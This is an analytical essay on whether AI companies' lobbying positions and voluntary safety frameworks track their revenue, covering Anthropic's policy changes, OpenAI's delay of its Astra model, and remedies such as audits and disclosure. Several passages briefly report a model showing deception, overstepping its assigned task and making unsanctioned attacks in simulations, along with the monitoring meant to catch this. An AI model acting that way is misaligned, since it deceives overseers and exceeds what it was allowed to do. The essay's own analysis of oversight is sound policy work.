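The revenue from the contract alone would be easy to replace. The two-year agreement was capped at $200 million, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. At $20 a month, about 417,000 new subscribers would bring in the same amount. Booth reports that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the break. Free downloads are not subscriptions, but that much publicity could plausibly attract enough subscribers to make up for the loss.

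Easier hiring could also offset some of what Anthropic lost by refusing the Pentagon's terms. A few hundred people can determine how good a frontier developer's models are, and some of them care about military uses of their work. Anthropic might have lost staff if it had agreed. Customers who worry about surveillance might also trust it more after the refusal. If such benefits meant that even a purely commercial company would refuse 60 per cent of the time, the chance of sincerity in the earlier example would fall from 80 to 57 per cent.

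When Anthropic refused, though, it could have expected to lose much more than the contract. Its revenue was running at $14 billion a year that month. If it saw a 10 per cent chance that Hegseth's broad version would hold and cost it half its revenue, the expected loss was $700 million a year, seven times the contract's value. Anthropic may have thought the risk much smaller, because it argued from the start that the law did not allow the broad version. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss falls to $70 million. The refusal is good evidence of belief if Anthropic took the threat seriously, but only moderate evidence if its lawyers had already dismissed it.

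The evidence also covers only what the company refused. Anthropic set limits in a contract, which is different from asking the government to adopt a rule, and a sincere objection to mass surveillance doesn't show that its case for chip controls is sincere. Its decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies, which cost a similar amount by its own estimate, is more closely related to chip controls.

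Other companies' choices should be read the same way. OpenAI may have objected to such uses and still made its deal with the Pentagon because it considered its own terms adequate. Meta took a risk when it refused to sign the EU code, because signing would have made it easier to show that it complied with the law. Its refusal is some evidence that Meta believes its objections, though signing would also have burdened its open models.

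Nvidia has not backed any rule that would cost it substantial sales. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it appears, because Huang says that selling American chips to China serves the United States. If he honestly believes that, he has no reason to support a rule that would reduce Nvidia's revenue there. Support for rules that would reduce a company's own revenue can count in Anthropic's favour, but Huang has had little chance to show his sincerity in that way.

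## What the evidence means for industry self-governance

AI companies wrote most of the safety rules they follow, so if revenue influences their positions on laws, it might influence those rules too. A voluntary safety rule also puts revenue at stake, because it can delay a product or make it more expensive to run. A company can rewrite its own rule without persuading a legislature, so by this argument, revenue should influence voluntary rules at least as easily as it influences lobbying positions.

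The evidence only partly supports the claim that AI companies' regulatory positions follow their revenue exposure. Nvidia's advice on chips fits the sales it hoped to make, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed state safety laws that burden them more than their larger rivals. A company that would oppose a rule as a law may still keep it voluntarily, because it controls the wording and wants customers, staff and regulators to trust it.

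Competition is a better reason to expect companies to weaken their voluntary rules. In Kennard's model of two firms in a market of size 100, each earns 1,111 when there is no rule. If a law adds a cost of 2 per unit to both firms, each earns 1,067. If only one firm accepts that cost voluntarily, it earns 1,024 and its competitor earns 1,156. The firm therefore loses about twice as much by acting alone as it would under the law. A company could therefore sincerely support a law and still drop the same rule from its own policy.

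### Scores for the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

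The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

Companies scored worst on protecting the weights of their unreleased models, averaging 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points there. All five sell access to closed models, so theft of the weights would cost them money. Meta, which was giving away its best models, scored zero, as did Nvidia. Commercial interest seems to explain this pattern, but the commitment never suited every signatory, and Wang and colleagues note that some hardly develop models at all.

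A company can score low without having broken its promises, because only one of the eight commitments covered public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some companies may already have been doing what they promised, so a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The White House never set up a way to monitor the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name the evidence that would count as success and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing.

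Repeated measurements are better for detecting whether companies loosen their own rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and the list of companies, which probably explains part of the fall, but can't easily explain why Meta fell so much further than Amazon, since both faced the same new indicators.

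Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release. Disclosing information about training data can be expensive, because copyright owners can use it in court. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. But commercial interest can also encourage openness. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which presumably want documentation before they buy.

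### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise with a weaker one on 24 February 2026.

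Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, a single company could not put some of the safeguards for more capable models in place alone. The research institute RAND had called its own strictest security standard "currently not possible".

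Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Unclear test results are a poor reason to relax a safety rule, because a cautious company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous would assume that it is. Anthropic says it did this in the doubtful cases. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it didn't make it harder for Anthropic to pause. The case for relaxing the rule therefore depends on the disadvantages of acting alone.

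The new policy makes delays depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
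| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the other three. The policy's introduction also describes this situation as likely enough to prepare for. The company would therefore be free to continue in the race it fears most.

In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers, and publish safety goals that it grades itself against. It calls these goals public targets, not hard commitments.

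The timing fits a revenue explanation. A pause would have cost Anthropic little in 2023, when it had few sales, but by February 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year. The same week, however, it broke with the Pentagon and put far more than one contract at risk. Anthropic's belief that losing its place at the frontier would be bad for safety as well as for business would also explain the change. We can't tell from this episode which motive was stronger, but Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it became expensive.

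Anthropic had also narrowed the policy in May 2025, when it first applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from theft. The reasoning is defensible, but the company eased the standard just as it had to meet it. Anthropic issued three more versions between February and the end of May 2026. The board must approve each change after consulting a trust that chooses some of the board's members, but nobody outside the company and the trust has to agree.

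In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer thought any laboratory's safety promises were worth much. The policy change also bears out Anthropic's warning, made when it endorsed California's SB 53, that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back on safety.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

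OpenAI had adopted a similar clause ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its release.

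Google added a looser version to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It said its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society unless everyone applies them.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, a second such model adds much less danger than the first, so the worse the rival behaves, the easier it is for OpenAI to conclude that relaxing its own rules would make little difference. If several developers reason this way, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

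Conditional promises can also push standards up, because a company that will match its rivals' safeguards gives them a reason to strengthen theirs. This works only if each company can see what the others do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Independent inspection would help even if it never led to a fine, because it would let careful companies verify one another's safeguards.

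### When OpenAI's rules held

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that voluntary rules can bind. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), its Preparedness Framework then required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were ready.

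OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

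OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

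The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). If the original model would have added 20 per cent to OpenAI's revenue and the delay lasted 30 days, the company lost about $210 million, or 1.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $13 billion. Both assumptions are invented, and OpenAI was earning more by late 2026, but the estimate is probably in the right range. The loss is similar to the amount Anthropic said it gave up by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

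Outside pressure also helps explain OpenAI's restraint. After the Hugging Face attack in July, regulators, journalists and customers were watching closely. Jackson adds that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes it less likely that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity.

The decision also depended on a standard that OpenAI set and applied itself. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group that oversees the framework, and in August the company said it would revise the framework. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson concludes that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making that decision.

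OpenAI kept a rule that caused weeks of delay and took some computing power, while Anthropic dropped a rule that could have stopped its development indefinitely. Anthropic explains its decision in similar terms, saying that it met its ASL-3 standard at "reasonable costs" but changed the policy because later levels might not be so affordable. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases suggest that whether a company keeps a rule depends more on the size of the burden than on whether there is one.

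### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-governance. American chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the programme had no explicit penalties for those that didn't. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members, using the emissions that factories had to report to the federal government, and found that members improved more slowly.

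Companies choose whether to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that the programme made members worse. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

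Self-regulation works better under outside scrutiny. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American companies that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern.

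King and Lenox could evaluate the chemical industry's Responsible Care program only because a law already required factories to report their emissions. AI companies have no equivalent requirement, so Wang and colleagues had to score the companies on what the companies chose to publish, which is weaker evidence of how they behave.

Voluntary rules can also reduce the demand for binding ones. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Learning about a modest voluntary environmental programme made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

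In a September 2026 post, OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories build common safety standards "with or without government support", which is close to the industry-wide schemes that had the largest effect in the experiments. But OpenAI endorsed several binding bills in the same post. Anthropic points out that company frameworks like its own helped to shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, so voluntary rules did not prevent those laws. The voluntary rules may have limited the laws, though, because much of what the laws require is that companies publish frameworks, which the leading companies already had.

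### When it makes sense to rely on companies

The best argument for self-governance is that AI companies know the most about their models, because they run them, see how people use them and employ many of the people who can test them. That knowledge is useful to government only if the companies share it fairly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology firms can withhold inconvenient results, publish favourable ones and design studies to produce the results they want.

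One of their examples is Meta's research on its own platforms. A company study of benefits to users' well-being counted results as significant if the p-value was below 0.1. When Meta worked with outside researchers on possible harm to the 2020 election, they used a stricter test that corrected for the number of questions asked. They found that leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they reported the effect as not significant, though it would have been significant under the well-being study's threshold. Stricter standards are often right when researchers ask many questions, but a company should apply the same standards whether the findings are good or bad for it.

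A company's expertise deserves most weight when the company fixes its test before it sees the results, or when outsiders can repeat the test. Casper and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for such evidence, and list 15 goals for policies that would produce it. They also point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, which made the source of its argument harder to see.

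Self-governance also has the advantage of speed. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, while Illinois's audit requirement will take effect about a year and a half after the governor signed it. That is a reason to let companies go beyond the law. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them, so the law still has to set a minimum that companies can't lower on their own.

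Companies also sometimes accept real costs, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Governments can reasonably count on this when the cost is limited and a failure would also hurt the company. They have less reason to when the cost is open-ended, competitors are close behind, or most of the harm would fall on people who are not the company's customers.

### How to judge a company's advice

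An official or journalist should begin by separating a company's factual claims from its recommendations, because facts can be checked whoever states them. Four questions then help to decide how much weight the advice deserves:

1. **What does the company earn from the outcome?** Count sales it would lose or regain, and also costs that the rule would impose on its competitors.
2. **Has it ever argued against its interest?** The position must have cost something. Opposing a bill that was never likely to pass doesn't count for much.
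3. **Who else says the same?** Look for people with a different interest. Five chipmakers who agree about chip exports are closer to one witness than to five.
4. **Can anyone outside check the claim?** If so, check it, and the speaker's motives matter much less.

The table applies the questions to one claim or request from each of three companies.

| Advice | What the company earns | Against its interest? | Who else agrees | Can outsiders check it? |
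|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: a chip ban strengthens Huawei | Sales worth 2 to 11 per cent of its revenue | It has not backed a rule that would cost it substantial sales | AMD, which shares the interest | Partly. Analysts can estimate Huawei's output, but not what China would have done without the bans |
| Anthropic: tighter controls could give America a 12 to 24-month lead by 2028 | No direct sales, but weaker Chinese rivals and perhaps more chips | Yes on other issues, not on chip controls | Lawmakers in both parties who want tighter controls and sell no AI | Not before 2028, and Anthropic has not said what result would prove it wrong |
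| OpenAI: California should require developers to monitor models in training | Rivals would bear a cost that it already pays | Its own restraint cost money, but the request costs it little | The head of an AI control company, who also called the rule a moat | Yes, if inspectors can test the monitoring |

None of these answers shows that the advice is wrong, but they help the reader decide what to check next. Checking Nvidia's claim requires independent estimates of Huawei's production. Checking Anthropic's requires a stated condition for failure, such as a date by which Chinese models should have fallen further behind. OpenAI's request is the easiest to act on, because an inspector could plant dangerous behaviour in a test run and see whether the monitors caught it. When a company has a large stake, has never argued against its own interest and makes a claim that nobody can check, an official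 should record the advice as the company's preference and look elsewhere for the facts.

### Remedies and their gaps

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports (California since January 2026, New York from January 2027) | The company's stated rules and notice of serious failures | The company can rewrite the rules |
| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Evidence of whether the company followed its framework | A company can pass by following a weak framework |
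| Inspection by the European Commission (since August 2026) | Direct testing of models, with power to restrict sales | The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release |
| Disclosure of the side taken in lobbying (Colorado and Massachusetts) | A dated position on each bill | Private calls by executives who aren't registered lobbyists |

Neither of the first two remedies would have stopped Anthropic's February 2026 change. California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both at once. An Illinois audit would have checked the company against whichever version was in force, and Anthropic issued four versions in about three months that year.

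The leading developers have also begun to write separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements. This separation is sensible, but it may mean that regulators and auditors enforce the narrower documents while the more ambitious promises stay voluntary. A legislature could close this gap by setting minimum safeguards itself, or by requiring an outside body to approve any change that weakens a framework. Internal bodies such as OpenAI's safety group and Nvidia's new export-control committee can't do this, because the companies that created them can overrule or dissolve them.

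The EU's regulatory powers go furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The exemption for research could matter a great deal, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The scope of the exemption is debatable, but inspectors who can act only after release would be too late to prevent that kind of failure.

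The easiest remedy would be to require companies to disclose their lobbying positions. They already list bills by number in their federal reports, so Congress could add a box for support, opposition or requested changes, with a line describing the changes. Readers could then have seen which chip bills Nvidia was fighting in early 2026 without relying on leaks. The box would not have covered calls from Nvidia's general counsel to the commerce secretary unless the counsel counted as a lobbyist. That depends on spending at least 20 per cent of working time on lobbying, so Congress would also need to lower the threshold for senior executives.
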